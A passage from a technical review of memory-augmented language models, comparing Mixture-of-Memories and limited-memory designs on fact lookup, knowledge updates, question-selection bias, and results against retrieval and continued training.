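The largest demand is on the store, which has to hold old facts as well as new ones. An ordinary model with retrieval can fall back on its weights when the store lacks a page, but a limited-memory model can't. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 T-REx lookups by hand, 64% were exact matches and 10% failed because the database had no entry. Most of the rest failed because the sentence gave too little context or the query was ambiguous. Feldman and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-only store served web text poorly, so they built the one with 2.2 billion entries. Both groups' stores hold short facts, a format that doesn't fit explanations or arguments.

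Feldman and colleagues report that a model with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. That is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is not like for like, because the benchmark is meant to measure stored knowledge, and the larger models answer from memory while the small one uses its store. Results against retrieval at the same scale are mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-2 four Wikipedia passages per question, and it beat their model of equal size on T-REx by 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because T-REx takes its sentences from Wikipedia. Their model scored higher on obscure subjects, by 52.0% to 37.5%.

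### Two hundred facts that a model gets wrong

Mixture-of-Memories adds memory to two existing models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues leave the models' weights unchanged, so whatever the models have memorised stays there. Two extra networks, trained on Wikipedia text from 2021 to imitate a nearest-neighbour store, adjust the prediction for each token, and a small router sets how much weight each one gets. New facts go into a separate *explicit memory*, a list of questions and answers that anyone can add to without training.

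For each question, the system finds the most similar stored question. A simple classifier, the gate, then estimates whether the stored answer is right. If the answer passes, the system applies the kNN-LM formula with λ at 0.8 and all of p_store on the stored answer. Because 0.8 is more than half, the system always copies that answer word for word. If the answer fails, λ is zero. In the PayPal example, this rule would override "Alex" without changing any other sentence.

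Lu and colleagues also let the router set the weight given to the explicit memory. The same store then added only 0.75 to 1.23 points on three question sets, compared with 7.87 to 8.86 points with the gate. The router had trained while the store was empty or nearly so, and had learned to give it almost no weight. This can happen in any system that learns how much weight to give its store, if the facts are added after training.

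To test updates, the researchers drew 200 "new" and 200 "old" questions for each model from the training part of Natural Questions. A question was new if the model answered it wrongly both with and without the two extra networks, and old if it answered correctly both times. They wrote the 200 new facts into an empty store and asked all 400 questions again. On the new questions, exact match rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and to 99.5% for Mistral. One of the 400 old answers (200 per model) changed. Llama had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, but after the update it answered "May 11, 2018", which the gate had accepted from an unrelated entry.

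The near-perfect scores are less impressive because each question was identical to the one stored with its answer. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures whether the system can read back text written into it, not whether it can handle other wordings. The old questions are also a mild test, because the hard case for a gate is a stored fact that closely resembles an unchanged one, and random questions rarely produce that.

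#### New to the model, or new to the world

If a test counts facts as new when the model can't answer questions about them without retrieval, it doesn't need the model's knowledge cutoff, which developers often omit or misstate. This method also guarantees a closed-book score near zero, so informed guessing can't inflate the measured gain from retrieval.

But it doesn't pick facts that postdate the training text. Google collected the Natural Questions searches years before either model's training ended, so the 200 "new" answers are mostly old facts that the model never learned well. Some may still be in the weights, like the newer office-holders that models in the study by Hossain and colleagues favoured only when the question included a date. A model can also be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty, or because it words a correct answer differently and the scoring requires an exact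 match.

Choosing questions because a model failed them also overstates how much the model doesn't know. Suppose a model has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, depending on the wording. It will fail about 700 of them. If somebody rewords those 700 and asks again, the model will get about 210 right without any update. This doesn't affect Lu and colleagues' result, because they kept the wording fixed, but it would affect anyone who reused their method with reworded questions and no second closed-book run.

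Each model also gets its own 200 questions, and stronger models get harder ones, so the scores aren't comparable across models. A set chosen by date is the same for every model with an earlier training cutoff. It can also separate new facts from changed ones, which isn't possible when questions are chosen because the model got them wrong, since a wrong answer may be a guess or a value that was once correct.

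#### Against retrieval and continued training

Lu and colleagues compared their system with other methods on five established question sets, not on the 200 new facts. These are the average scores, which combine several measures:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Retrieval of five Wikipedia passages | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| Continued pre-training on Wikipedia | 30.5 | 32.7 |
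| LoRA training on Wikipedia | 32.3 | 29.9 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 37.1 | 36.8 |

Mixture-of-Memories had the best average for both models, although retrieval beat it by 6.8 points with Mistral on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The comparison favours Mixture-of-Memories because its explicit memory held questions and answers from the training part of each benchmark, while the retrieval system had Wikipedia passages. When a test question resembles a training question, the gate can copy a finished answer, whereas the retrieval system has to find the fact in running text.

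Both models had very probably seen Wikipedia already, so continued training had little chance to help on the five benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore don't show which method would work best for new facts. On the 910 questions about late 2023, where the training text contained new facts, retrieval still did far better.

The explicit memory also searches the whole list for each question and retrieves only one entry. Lu and colleagues expect more wrong entries to get past the gate as the list grows, and they recommend the design for targeted corrections, not for very large stores.
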